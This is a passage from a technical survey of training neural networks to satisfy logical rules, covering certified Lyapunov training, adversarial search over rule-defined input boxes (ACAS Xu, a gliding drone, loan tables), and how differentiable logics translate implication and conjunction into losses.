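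The $K + 1$ rule for the compute used in gradient training holds at any network size, but solvers scale much worse. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that the original checks on the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks took seconds to days, and some never finished.

*CGDTest* (Nagisetty, Graves and colleagues, 2023) compared tools of all three kinds on image classifiers with 6,000 to 138 million parameters, allowing 600 seconds per case. The scores imply that its gradient search solved at least 97% of the cases, while Marabou, a solver-based verifier, solved between 10% and 20%. The test suits gradient methods, which can succeed only where a violation exists.

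### General rules since 2024

The clearest comparison on a general "if-then" rule comes from Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*. They trained small networks to steer simulated systems, such as a hovering drone, back to a resting state. Alongside the controller they trained a Lyapunov function $V$, which acts like a measure of energy. Write $x$ for the current state, $x^+$ for the next one and $B$ for the box of states under study. The rule is

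$$V(x) < \rho \;\Rightarrow\; V(x^+) \le (1 - c)\,V(x) \;\wedge\; x^+ \in B$$

where $\rho$ and $c$ are positive constants. If this holds throughout $B$, the system settles from every starting state with $V(x) < \rho$. They measure the violation as the smaller of $\rho - V(x)$ and the amount by which the head fails, which is positive only when the body is true and the head is false.

A network could satisfy the rule vacuously by making $V$ large everywhere, so that almost no states satisfy the rule's body. Shi and colleagues therefore sample random states and add a penalty whenever too few of them have $V(x) < \rho$.

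Like ART, their method bounds the violation in each region and splits the regions it cannot yet verify. It also adds a small PGD penalty. The previous best method trained on counterexamples found with PGD and ran a verifier afterwards. The table compares the two methods and gives the guaranteed states as a share of the box, calculated from the volumes that Shi and colleagues report.

| System | Inputs | PGD: training | Verification | Guaranteed share | Bounds: training | Verification | Guaranteed share |
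|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 min | 33 s | 42% | 1.7 min | 1.8 s | 88% |
| Pendulum, partly observed | 4 | 7.3 min | 94 s | 27% | 11.8 min | 5.3 s | 52% |
| Drone | 6 | 8.1 min | 1.1 h | 0.06% | 1.5 h | 49 s | 1.0% |
| Drone, partly observed | 8 | 7.5 min | 8.9 h | 0.0007% | 2.0 h | 0.8 h | 0.11% |

Both methods end with a proof, but training on bounds gives a larger guaranteed region and much faster verification. Some of the speed comes from giving the verifier the regions from training. Without them, verification on the partly observed drone did not finish in 12 hours. The guaranteed share still shrinks quickly as inputs are added, even though the number of regions grew to more than 20 million.

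These controllers have only eight neurons in each hidden layer. Other recent work on general rules also uses small networks. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (Chung and Kousik, 2025) trains a network so that its exact set of possible outputs avoids an unsafe region, and reports that the method is effective for up to 240 neurons. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains on bounds over a partitioned input space to obtain guarantees for systems with random disturbances. It proves that, under certain assumptions about the bounds, the lowest achievable penalty tends to zero as the partition gets finer. Solvers are also still used, as in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), which speeds up a loop that alternates between training a stability certificate for a spacecraft controller and verifying it.

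Proofs are possible for far larger networks when the rule is only that small changes to an input must not change its label. Gowal and colleagues trained models with up to 17 million parameters in 2018, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a method, LipNeXt, for models with billions. Those proofs cover only a small neighbourhood of each image. Proving a rule over a whole input space requires dividing the space into many regions, and cutting each of eight inputs into ten parts produces 100 million. Shi and colleagues suggest also splitting on the activations of neurons inside the network, which might allow proofs over more inputs.

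## Where the adversary may search: from small neighbourhoods to whole input regions, 2022 to 2025

Until 2022, most gradient searches for violations covered a small ball around each training example, containing every input that differs from the example by at most the ball's radius $\varepsilon$. DL2's language allowed other regions, but Fischer and colleagues tested it only close to training images. From 2022, verification researchers began to ask what searching these balls tests, and then to run the same search over regions that the rule itself defines.

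### Rules about sensor readings

A ball suits photographs, because a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. The rules for a controller usually cover whole ranges of sensor readings, whether or not the training data contain any examples there. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks show the difference. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote out the ten rules for them. These networks give each advisory a score, and the lowest score marks the best action. If the other aircraft (the intruder) is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" must never be the worst action:

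$$\rho \ge 55{,}947.691 \;\wedge\; v_{\text{own}} \ge 1145 \;\wedge\; v_{\text{int}} \le 60 \;\Rightarrow\; y_{\text{clear}} < \max(\text{the other four scores})$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance in feet (about 17 km), and the speeds of the two aircraft are in feet per second. The body leaves the two angles free. Together with the full range of each input, it describes a box:

| Input | Full range | Range in the rule |
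|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 | 55,947.691 to 60,760 |
| Direction of the intruder | −π to π | −π to π |
| Heading of the intruder | −π to π | −π to π |
| Own speed | 100 to 1,200 | 1,145 to 1,200 |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 | 0 to 60 |

The box takes up 7.9% of the distances, 5% of the own speeds and 5% of the intruder's speeds, or about one part in 5,000 of the whole input space. A training set of 10,000 inputs drawn uniformly would have about two inside the box. Balls around the training inputs would still leave most of the space unsearched. If each input variable runs from 0 to 1 and a ball reaches 0.05 in each direction, it covers a hundred-thousandth of the space, so 10,000 balls cover at most a tenth. Larger balls would cross the edge of the box, and the penalty would then apply to inputs outside the rule. Searching the box directly avoids both problems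 and needs no training examples inside it.

Rules for controllers also tend to allow several actions. Flinkow and colleagues give the example of an intruder that is dangerously close, where the natural rule forbids "clear of conflict" and permits any of the four turns. Expressing this rule takes a formula with "or" rather than a label.

A precise rule may still forbid behaviour that a network's designers accept. Katz and colleagues found that 35 of the 36 networks they checked broke the rule about the distant intruder. They later judged this acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Training on the rule would have penalized this behaviour.

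### Four definitions of robustness

In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021), which appeared at a verification conference in 2022, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues still worked with balls around training examples. They separated the rule from the training method by writing what each of four popular methods tries to achieve as a formula that training, attacks and verification can share. All four formulas begin "for every $x$ within $\varepsilon$ of the training example $\hat x$".

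| Definition | What must hold at $x$ | Training method they associate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The correct label has the highest score | Adding altered copies of images to the training data |
| Strong classification robustness | The correct label's probability exceeds $\eta$ | Logical constraints, as in DL2 |
| Standard robustness | $\lVert f(x) - f(\hat x)\rVert \le \delta$ | Adversarial training |
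| Lipschitz robustness | $\lVert f(x) - f(\hat x)\rVert \le L\,\lVert x - \hat x\rVert$ | Limits on how steeply the output can change |

Some of these definitions imply others. A Lipschitz-robust network also has standard robustness with $\delta = \varepsilon L$, because the Lipschitz limit never exceeds $\varepsilon L$. The converse fails because the Lipschitz limit shrinks towards zero near $\hat x$, while $\delta$ stays fixed. Strong classification robustness implies ordinary classification robustness for thresholds such as DL2's 0.52.

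Standard and classification robustness don't imply each other. Suppose a network gives a blurred digit a 51% probability of being a seven. A small change to the image that lowers this to 49% can flip the label while barely moving the output. A change that raises it to 91% moves the output a long way but leaves the label unchanged. Casadio and colleagues prefer the standard and Lipschitz definitions for this reason. They add that both classification definitions can contradict themselves near the border between two labels, where a point between two training examples might need to have both labels.

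### Random points, searched points and proofs

The same paper distinguishes three measures of how well a network follows a rule. For a test set $\mathcal{X}$, let $P(x)$ stand for the requirement in the table's middle column, and let $\mathbb{I}$ be 1 if a statement is true and 0 otherwise. Constraint accuracy draws $n$ random points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the ball around each example and counts how many satisfy the requirement:

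$$\text{constraint accuracy} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{\hat x \in \mathcal{X}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}\big[P(x_j)\big]$$

Constraint security replaces the random points with the one point $A(\hat x)$ that an attack returns, in their case PGD:

$$\text{constraint security} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{\hat x \in \mathcal{X}} \mathbb{I}\big[P(A(\hat x))\big]$$

Verified satisfaction, which they call constraint satisfaction, counts the examples for which a verifier proves the requirement at every point of the ball. If 1% of every ball breaks the rule, constraint accuracy is about 99% and verified satisfaction is 0%. Constraint security is 0% if the attack always succeeds and higher if it sometimes fails. (Fischer and colleagues had used the name "constraint accuracy" for results at searched points, which in these terms is constraint security.)

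Constraint accuracy was nearly useless in their tests. It was 100% for standard robustness and over 98% for strong classification robustness, and they left it out of the detailed results as deceptively high. The proof results were very different. They trained small networks, with 30 hidden neurons, on clothing images (FASHION) and traffic signs (GTSRB), and ran the verifier Marabou on 200 test images from each. The table shows the percentage of images for which Marabou found a proof, for pixel changes of up to 0.1.

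| Training | FASHION: label cannot change | FASHION: output moves at most 10 | GTSRB: label cannot change | GTSRB: output moves at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Strong classification penalty | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard penalty | 2.0 | 65.8 | 3.0 | 24.0 |
| Lipschitz penalty | 34.0 | 100.0 | 4.5 | 97.0 |

Casadio and colleagues conclude that one should train for a stronger rule than the one to be verified. But with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $L = 10$, the Lipschitz penalty allows the output to move by at most 1, while the standard penalty allows 10. This tighter limit may be a simpler explanation for some of the Lipschitz penalty's advantage. A standard penalty with $\delta = 1$ would have tested this. None of the networks satisfied the Lipschitz rule itself on any image.

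The penalties lowered accuracy little or not at all. On slightly larger networks, with 100 hidden neurons, the Lipschitz penalty lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 86.6% on FASHION and raised it from 92.4% to 93.1% on GTSRB. Ordinary adversarial training lowered it more, to 85.1% on FASHION and 83.5% on GTSRB.

They also tried adding two altered copies of each image to the training data, altered either at random or with FGSM. Both versions left the small networks less robust than ordinary training did. On an 18-layer network the extra copies improved robustness, but less than the other methods did. Since the FGSM copies did badly too, the comparison is as much evidence against this way of using altered images as it is against random sampling.

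### From a rule's body to a box

In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues extended the search from balls to boxes. Their framework takes rules of the form

$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$$

where the body $P$ concerns only the input and the head $Q$ concerns the network's output. The body becomes the region to search and the head becomes the loss, through DL2 or another differentiable logic. A rule such as transitivity of entailment, whose body depends on the network's own judgements, doesn't fit this form.

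Translating the body starts with conditions on single inputs, such as "the intruder's speed is at most 60". Each condition becomes a box with that limit on one side and the full range of every other input. "And" becomes the overlap of two boxes, which is also a box, with the larger lower limit and the smaller upper limit for each input. "Or" becomes the union, and "not" becomes everything outside.

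Unions and complements of boxes are usually not boxes. One ACAS Xu rule covers distant intruders that are well off to the left or well off to the right, so its input region is two separate boxes. The software stores one lower and one upper limit for each input, so a rule of this kind would need a search in each box.

Once the box is known, the search runs PGD inside it. If a step takes the intruder's speed to 72, the search resets it to 60, the box's upper limit. The training objective is again the data loss, weighted by $\lambda$, plus the searched penalty, weighted by $1-\lambda$.

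The step size is harder to choose for a box than for a ball. In the ACAS Xu box, the distance can vary by about 4,800 feet and an angle by about 6.3 radians, so no single step suits both. Rescaling each input to run from 0 to 1 helps, as Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*. Flinkow and colleagues also use a modified version of AutoPGD, a search that starts with large steps and halves them when the loss stops improving.

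They also balance the two losses automatically, using GradNorm. It adjusts the weights during training so that neither loss's gradient dominates, and it gives more influence to the loss that is falling more slowly. Earlier studies searched for a good weight by trial and error, which required a full training run for each candidate.

### Digits

Their test on MNIST uses the smoothness rule from the first section. The box here is the ball around each image, restricted to pixel values from 0 to 1. The network trained for 100 passes through the data, and each search used 20 steps from each of 30 random starting points.

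| Training | Prediction accuracy | Constraint accuracy (random points) | Constraint security (searched points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.30% | 85.64% | 0.49% |
| With DL2 penalty | 96.96% | 98.08% | 92.38% |

The penalty raised the score at random points by 12 points and the score at searched points by 92, but it also raised the error rate from 0.70% to 3.04%.

The figures come from whichever of the last ten passes had the highest product of the three percentages on the test set. Choosing on the test set makes them somewhat optimistic, but can hardly explain a rise from 0.49% to 92.38%.

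### A gliding drone

The ACAS Xu training data are not public, so Flinkow and colleagues used a drone controller that Kessler and colleagues had proposed. The simulated, centimetre-scale drone is modelled on the gliding seed of the Javan cucumber. It should follow the line $y = -x$, descending one metre for every metre forward. The network steers the drone by shifting its centre of mass, and outputs the new position as a number between 0.181 and 0.193. Higher values pitch the drone down and lower values pitch it up. The six inputs are two velocities, the pitch angle, its rate of change, and the position $(x, y)$.

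They trained a separate network for each of four rules:

- Far above: if the drone is at least 2 metres above the line, the output must be at least 0.187.
- On course: if it is within 2 metres of the line and its pitch angle is between −0.786 and −0.747 radians, the output must lie between 0.184 and 0.19.
- Diving: if it is at most 2 metres above the line, moving fast and pitching down quickly, the output must be at most 0.187.
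- Smoothness: near the line, the output may change by at most 0.3 times the distance between two inputs.

The table compares ordinary training with DL2 training. The error is the root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of the difference between the network's output and the correct output. It was 0.00036 for the ordinary network.

| Rule | Ordinary: random points | Ordinary: searched points | DL2: searched points | DL2: error |
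|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far above | 96.88% | 34.38% | 98.44% | 0.00066 |
| On course | 23.44% | 0.00% | 95.31% | 0.00104 |
| Diving | 0.00% | 0.00% | 95.31% | 0.00123 |
| Smoothness | 57.81% | 0.00% | 71.88% | 0.00185 |

All the DL2-trained networks satisfied their rules at every random point. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests 64 test cases, or about 30% of the 216 control decisions that Kessler and colleagues recorded from nine simulated flights. With 64 cases, 98.44% means one failure and 95.31% means three, so the differences between the best results are too small to matter, though the improvements over ordinary training are far larger.

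The error rose with every rule, by a factor of 1.8 for "far above" and 5.1 for smoothness. The output range is only 0.012 wide, so the error with the smoothness rule is about 15% of it, compared with 3% for the ordinary network. Some of the increase with the diving rule may be deliberate, since Kessler and colleagues included that rule to describe a desirable behaviour that the data lacked. Flinkow and colleagues didn't fly the retrained networks in simulation, so it is unclear whether the errors would take the drone off course.

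The search was probably most useful for the "far above" rule, where random sampling found a violation in 3% of cases and the search found one in 66%. The ordinary network broke the diving rule at every random point, so sampling would have supplied many violations to penalize. The experiments did not include a network trained on random points from the same boxes, a control that the 2017 and 2018 studies also lacked.

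The searches for the drone networks took 50 steps from each of 80 starting points, or up to 4,000 gradient computations per training example at each update. This is feasible because the controller has only about 2,600 weights. All the experiments, including MNIST, took a total of 26 hours and 37 minutes on rented hardware, an A100 graphics processor for the digits and a Google TPU for the drone.

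### When one limit depends on another

The drone's original rules have limits that vary, unlike the constant limits of a box. Kessler and colleagues define "far above the line" as $y \ge 2 - x$ when the threshold is 2 metres, so the lower limit on $y$ changes with $x$. On a plot of $x$ against $y$, this region has a diagonal edge, while the sides of a box are parallel to the axes.

Flinkow and colleagues made the limit constant by replacing $x$ with the position $x_0$ of a training example, which gives $y \ge 2 - x_0$. The published definitions put no limit on $x$, so for a training example at $x_0 = 10$, the box contains every point with $y \ge -8$, including $x = 1$, $y = -7$. A drone there is 6 metres below the line, but the altered rule requires it to pitch down. Holding $x$ at $x_0$ during the search would prevent this, but the search would then cover only the positions in the training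 data.

Flinkow and colleagues mention another shape, the convex hull (the smallest convex set around the valid inputs), as the most accurate choice, but say that constructing it would take a lot of computation. A single diagonal edge takes less, because moving a point to the nearest place on a straight edge is simple arithmetic. The point $(1, -7)$ falls short of $x + y \ge 2$ by 8, so adding 4 to each coordinate moves it to $(5, -3)$, on the edge. DL2 already covers this case, since it can search inside any convex set with a fast projection.

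### Tables with linked columns

Rows of a table often have much tighter links between their inputs. In a set of loan applications, the monthly instalment $I$ follows from the loan amount $A$, the monthly interest rate $R$ and the number of months $T$:

$$I = \frac{A\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}$$

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14. If the adversary raises the loan to 10,500, the instalment must become 348.75, or the row describes a loan that can't exist. The valid rows form a curved surface inside the box, so a search that changes each column separately will almost always leave it.

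In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) tried to make a classifier accept loan applications that it had rejected. Plain PGD changed the decision for 22.20% of the applications, but none of the altered applications was valid. A solver could then make only a few of them valid, and those no longer fooled the classifier.

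They then built the links into the search with a method called C-PGD. It turns each link into a penalty that is zero when the link holds, much as DL2 does, and subtracts the penalties from the loss the adversary maximizes. The altered rows were valid for 61.68% of the applications and changed the decision for 22.03%, but met both conditions for only 9.85%. Fischer and colleagues had predicted this kind of conflict when they removed the conditions on the input from DL2's loss.

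MoEvA2, a search from the same paper that doesn't use gradients, did far better, succeeding on 97.48% of the applications. It starts with a population of copies of the original row, which is already valid. It then recombines and mutates them, and selects those that do best on the classifier's score, the size of the change and the validity of the row.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) improved the gradient search by repairing the row at every step. When a link determines one column from others, as with the instalment, the search recomputes that column. It also adapts its step size as AutoPGD does, and starts both from the original row and from a random point nearby. On one neural network for the loan data, the older gradient attack left accuracy on the rejected applications unchanged at 68.3%, while the new one reduced it to 0.2%.

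The new gradient attack failed completely on network traffic data, which have 360 links between columns. On the same data, the evolutionary search reduced accuracy from 96.1% to zero on one of five networks and had little or no effect on three. The paper therefore combined the two methods, running the faster gradient search first and the evolutionary search only on the rows where the first attack failed. The combination was up to five times faster than the evolutionary search alone.

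These attacks search for inputs that the network mislabels, but the repair step would work equally well for a rule penalty whose body contains an equation. It is less certain that training needs this step. Simonetto and colleagues also trained their networks on examples from an ordinary PGD search, which may not be valid rows. On the loan data, this raised one network's accuracy under the combined attack from 0.0% to 63.0% and slightly raised its accuracy on unaltered rows. For another network, the same training reduced accuracy on unaltered rejected applications from 67.4% to zero.

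## Choosing the loss: vacuous satisfaction, differentiable logics and verified results

Besides a rule and a search region, adversarial regularization needs a formula that turns a violation into a numerical penalty. The formula determines which parts of the rule receive a gradient and whether the adversary has a gradient to follow. With a poor formula, training can bring the penalty close to zero while the network learns nothing that the rule's author intended.

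### Meeting a rule by making its body false

An "if-then" rule holds whenever its body (the "if" part) is false, so when the body depends on the network's own outputs, training can reduce the penalty by making the network stop asserting the body. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this with handwritten digits in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. They removed the labels of all the sixes in the MNIST training data and instead supplied the rule that if the network reads an image as a nine after a 180-degree rotation, the image is a six.

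Let $p$ be the probability of "nine" for the rotated image and $q$ the probability of "six" for the original. The Reichenbach implication, a common translation, gives the rule the truth value $1 - p + pq$, so the loss is $p(1-q)$. Gradient descent lowers $p$ with strength $1-q$ and raises $q$ with strength $p$. Suppose $p = 0.7$, and $q = 0.01$ because the network has never seen a labelled six. The strengths are then 0.99 and 0.7, which looks balanced.

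But the weights act on the probabilities through the logits, and passing through the logits multiplies the two strengths by $p(1-p) = 0.21$ and $q(1-q) = 0.0099$. The logit for "nine" gets a gradient of 0.21 and the logit for "six" gets 0.007, 30 times less. As $p$ falls, the gradient on $q$ weakens further.

This matches what happened with a DL2 penalty. The network learned not to read rotated sixes as nines, and the share of test sixes that satisfied the rule rose from 27.4% to 91.3%, but the network didn't recognize a single six.

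Whether a search makes vacuous satisfaction more or less of a problem depends on the rule. The bodies of the aircraft and drone rules describe only the input, so training can't make them false. For a rule like the one about sixes, a search has two opposite effects. It looks for instances where the body is strongly true, and in those the head gets more of the gradient. At $p = 0.99$ and $q = 0.01$, the two logits in the example receive equal gradients. But the search also finds inputs where the network still predicts that the body is true after training has suppressed it elsewhere, so the suppression can spread.

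Li and colleagues used no search, so their experiments don't show which effect is larger. Vacuous satisfaction can occur with or without search. The 2019 BERT models, trained on random sentences, mostly stopped making the judgements that would trigger one of their rules. Shi and colleagues bounded the violation over whole regions, but still had to add a penalty to keep the rule's body from becoming false almost everywhere.

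A network that never predicts a rule's body to be true scores 100% on constraint accuracy, constraint security and verified satisfaction, so stricter tests don't reveal vacuous satisfaction. Only a separate count of how often the body is true would show it.

### Learning how to satisfy the rule

Li and colleagues rewrite "if $P$ then $Q$" as "not $P$, or $Q$" and give each part a weight, which they call a dual variable. If $S(\neg P)$ and $S(Q)$ are the losses of the two parts, the loss of the rule is

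$$\min_{0 \le \tau \le 1}\; \tau\, S(\neg P) + (1-\tau)\, S(Q)$$

For "and", the weights maximize the weighted average instead of minimizing it. Training adjusts these weights by gradient steps alongside the network's parameters. The head gets a gradient of strength $1-\tau$ no matter how small the body's part of the loss becomes, whereas in DL2's product that gradient is zero once the body is false.

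Unlike DL2, the translation also never gives a stricter rule a lower loss than a looser one once the weights have converged. If $A$ fails by 0.5 and $B$ by 2, DL2 gives "$A$" a loss of 0.5 and "$A$ or $B$" a loss of 1, although "$A$ or $B$" is easier to satisfy.

However, the converged loss is the smaller of the two parts' losses, which is zero when the body is false. A gradient step on $\tau$ also moves weight towards whichever part has the smaller loss. The formula therefore doesn't exclude the shortcut. Any protection must come from the gradient the head receives while the weights are still changing.

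The second half of the method replaces the penalty weight $\lambda$. Li and colleagues treat the rule's loss as a random quantity that follows a normal distribution, cut off below zero, with mean $\mu$ (the computed loss) and spread $\delta$. Training pushes this distribution towards a spike at zero, which adds the following term to the data loss:

$$\log \delta + \frac{\mu^2}{2\delta^2} + \log\big(1 - \Phi(-\mu/\delta)\big)$$

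Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The paper drops the last term when updating $\delta$, which makes the best $\delta^2$ the average of $\mu^2$ over the data. (The paper prints the average of $\mu$ without the square, which doesn't follow from the formula.) The factor $1/(2\delta^2)$ acts as an automatic penalty weight. It is 2 when the typical loss is 0.5 and 50 when the typical loss is 0.1, so the rule's influence doesn't fade as violations shrink.

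The method worked very well on the task with the unlabelled sixes. But Takemura and Inoue (2026) got a different result in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, when they repeated the task with 10,000 training examples and five passes through the data. The table gives percentages from both studies.

| Study | Training | Accuracy, all digits | Sixes: body false | Sixes: head true |
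|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | No rule | 89.4 | 27.4 | 0.0 |
| Li and colleagues | DL2 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| Li and colleagues | Dual variables | 98.8 | 49.7 | 97.7 |
| Takemura and Inoue | No rule | 88.4 | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| Takemura and Inoue | Dual variables | 83.5 | 96.9 | 0.0 |
| Takemura and Inoue | Semantic Loss | 76.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Takemura and Inoue | DeepStochLog | 97.0 | 35.0 | 97.7 |
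| Takemura and Inoue | Matrix method | 96.7 | 77.7 | 92.3 |

In the repeat, the method with dual variables took the shortcut it was designed to avoid. Takemura and Inoue don't explain why. Shorter training is one possibility, since the outcome depends on how the weights move before they settle.

Takemura and Inoue's own method forbids the combination "the rotated image is a nine and the image is not a six". It adds up truth values and caps the sum. For this rule, that gives $\max(0, p - q)$ inside a logarithm, which is close to the inconsistency loss of 2017. They attribute the method's success to having one network output for each logical statement, though they acknowledge that NeurASP, which also has this feature, recognized none of the sixes. When they hid the nines instead of the sixes, their method recognized 65.6% of the hidden digits, while DeepStochLog, which combines networks with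 probabilistic grammars, recognized 96.2%.

Li and colleagues' other tests also favour their method, though none of them measures a rule's body and head separately. On handwritten formulas with 2% of the training data labelled, the calculated result was correct for 65.1% of formulas with their method, 62.9% with DL2 and 57.4% when training without the rule. The rule, that two operators can't stand next to each other, held for 82.4% of formulas with their method, 57.5% with DL2 and 64.0% when training without it. For shortest distances in a graph, the mean squared error was 7.09 with their method, 14.21 with DL2 and 8.90 without rules.

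A network can learn the wrong thing from a rule even when the rule holds in the intended way, and no choice of loss can help if the rules are ambiguous. Takemura and Inoue trained networks to read digits from sums alone, using 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network that reads twos as threes, threes as twos and fours as threes gets every sum right. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only one consistent reading. With that sum added, NeurASP's accuracy rose from 41.1% to 97.4% and the matrix method's from 41.1% to 68.3%. The accuracy of Logic Tensor Networks, a system based on fuzzy logic, stayed at 19.1%.

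### Raising the head or lowering the body

Fuzzy logics, which assign truth values between 0 and 1, have many versions of "if-then". In 2023, Flinkow and colleagues compared them by modifying DL2's class-similarity constraint. The original condition, "if the top label is car", is either true or false, and all fuzzy implications agree when the condition's truth value is exactly 0 or 1. The modified condition is "if the probability of car is at least 0.1", whose truth value can lie in between. They trained without searching for violations, using 10% of FASHION and 50% of CIFAR-10, with 10% of the labels wrong.

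The table shows the gradient of each implication at a body of 0.8 and a head of 0.3, and the test results. Accuracies are percentages.

| Implication | Truth value | Gradient: body | Gradient: head | FASHION: prediction | Constraint | CIFAR-10: prediction | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | – | – | – | 77.55 | 84.31 | 79.06 | 48.65 |
| Gödel: $b$ if $a > b$, otherwise 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 63.46 | 91.30 | 77.65 | 81.56 |
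| Kleene–Dienes: $\max(1-a, b)$ | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 75.39 | 80.59 | 78.82 | 72.94 |
| Łukasiewicz: $\min(1-a+b, 1)$ | 0.50 | −1 | 1 | 64.64 | 97.28 | 76.06 | 87.75 |
| Goguen: $b/a$ if $a > b$, otherwise 1 | 0.38 | −0.47 | 1.25 | 67.25 | 95.54 | 74.83 | 88.67 |
| Reichenbach: $1-a+ab$ | 0.44 | −0.70 | 0.80 | 76.79 | 92.56 | 79.14 | 80.51 |
| Reichenbach on squares: $\sqrt{1-a^2+a^2b^2}$ | 0.65 | −1.13 | 0.30 | 76.88 | 95.94 | 78.31 | 90.74 |
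| DL2 | – | – | – | 77.88 | 89.15 | 78.55 | 52.21 |

The Gödel implication never pushes the body down, so its gradient can't produce the shortcut. But when the network wrongly predicts that the body is true, training still raises the head, and accuracy on FASHION fell by 14 points. Part of that drop may be due to the penalty weight, which Flinkow and colleagues chose separately for each logic. The three implications that lost the most accuracy on FASHION had weights of 3 or 4, and all the others had 1 or less.

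The Reichenbach implication on squares combined high constraint accuracy with little loss of prediction accuracy. At the example point, it lowers the body almost four times as strongly as it raises the head, so some of its constraint accuracy may be vacuous. Flinkow and colleagues don't report how often the body was true.

DL2's poor result on CIFAR-10 may be due mostly to how it measures comparisons, rather than to how it handles implication. Suppose the network gives an image of a car a probability of 0.01 for truck and 0.03 for dog. DL2 measures the violation of "truck at least as high as dog" as the difference, 0.02. The fuzzy logics used a relative measure, the difference divided by the sum of the two values plus 0.05, which gives 0.22.

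### One conjunction in seven logics

The translation of "and" raises similar questions. In *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) designed a version of "and" for gradient-based learning with Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a logic for statements about signals over time. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) presents the theory of a newer logic, Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL).

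STL and QLL both use signed losses. A positive value is the amount by which a condition fails, and a negative value is the amount by which it holds. QLL translates "$a$ and $b$" and "$a$ or $b$" as

$$\tfrac{1}{p}\log\big(e^{pa} + e^{pb}\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\tfrac{1}{p}\log\big(e^{-pa} + e^{-pb}\big)$$

As the hardness $p$ grows, these approach the maximum and the minimum of the two losses. "Not $a$" becomes $-a$, and "if $a$ then $b$" becomes $b - a$. The implication's loss is the 2017 inconsistency loss without the cut-off at zero, so training can keep lowering it by making the body more and more false.

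The example in the table is an "and" whose first condition fails by 0.1 and whose second fails by 0.7. For the fuzzy logics, these violations become truth values of 0.9 and 0.3. The gradient columns show how much the loss changes with each violation. The last three columns are explained after the table.

| Logic | Loss | Gradient: first | Gradient: second | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
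|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel (minimum) | 0.70 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Yager, exponent 2 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.99 | No | Yes | No |
| Product | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.90 | No | Yes | Yes |
| DL2 (sum) | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| STL, parameter 5 | 0.69 | −0.03 | 1.00 | Yes | No | Yes |
| QLL, hardness 5 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.95 | No | Yes | Yes |

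DL2 weights both conditions equally, while the minimum gives the first no weight. QLL gives more weight to the worse violation but still gives some to the other. STL's negative entry means that a gradient step slightly increases the smaller violation.

The logics differ more when both conditions hold, say with margins of 0.1 and 0.7. DL2 and the fuzzy logics then give a flat loss, so an adversary has no gradient to follow. QLL gives a loss of −0.09, with a gradient of 0.95 on the condition closer to failing. STL behaves much the same, so with either logic the adversary can climb from a satisfied point towards a violation.

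### Three properties that exclude one another

An operation is idempotent if repeating a condition changes nothing, so that "$A$ and $A$" has the same value as "$A$". It is associative if the grouping of three conditions doesn't matter. Varnai and Dimarogonas call it shadow-lifting if, at any point where all the conditions have the same nonzero value, improving any one of them improves the result. (They require this only where the values are equal, which is how STL can have a negative gradient elsewhere.)

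They proved that no operation on two numbers has all three properties. The proof is short. Write the operation as $\circ$ and suppose that it is idempotent and shadow-lifting. Near the point where both inputs are 1, let the result rise at rate $r$ with the first input and at rate $s$ with the second, both positive. Now combine 1, $1+\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ for a tiny $\varepsilon$:

$$1 \circ \big((1+\varepsilon) \circ (1+\varepsilon)\big) = 1 \circ (1+\varepsilon) \approx 1 + s\varepsilon$$
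$$\big(1 \circ (1+\varepsilon)\big) \circ (1+\varepsilon) \approx 1 + rs\varepsilon + s\varepsilon$$

Associativity would make the two results equal, which requires $rs = 0$, but both rates are positive. The ordinary average, for example, is idempotent and shadow-lifting, but combining 1, 2 and 2 gives 1.5 with one grouping and 1.75 with the other.

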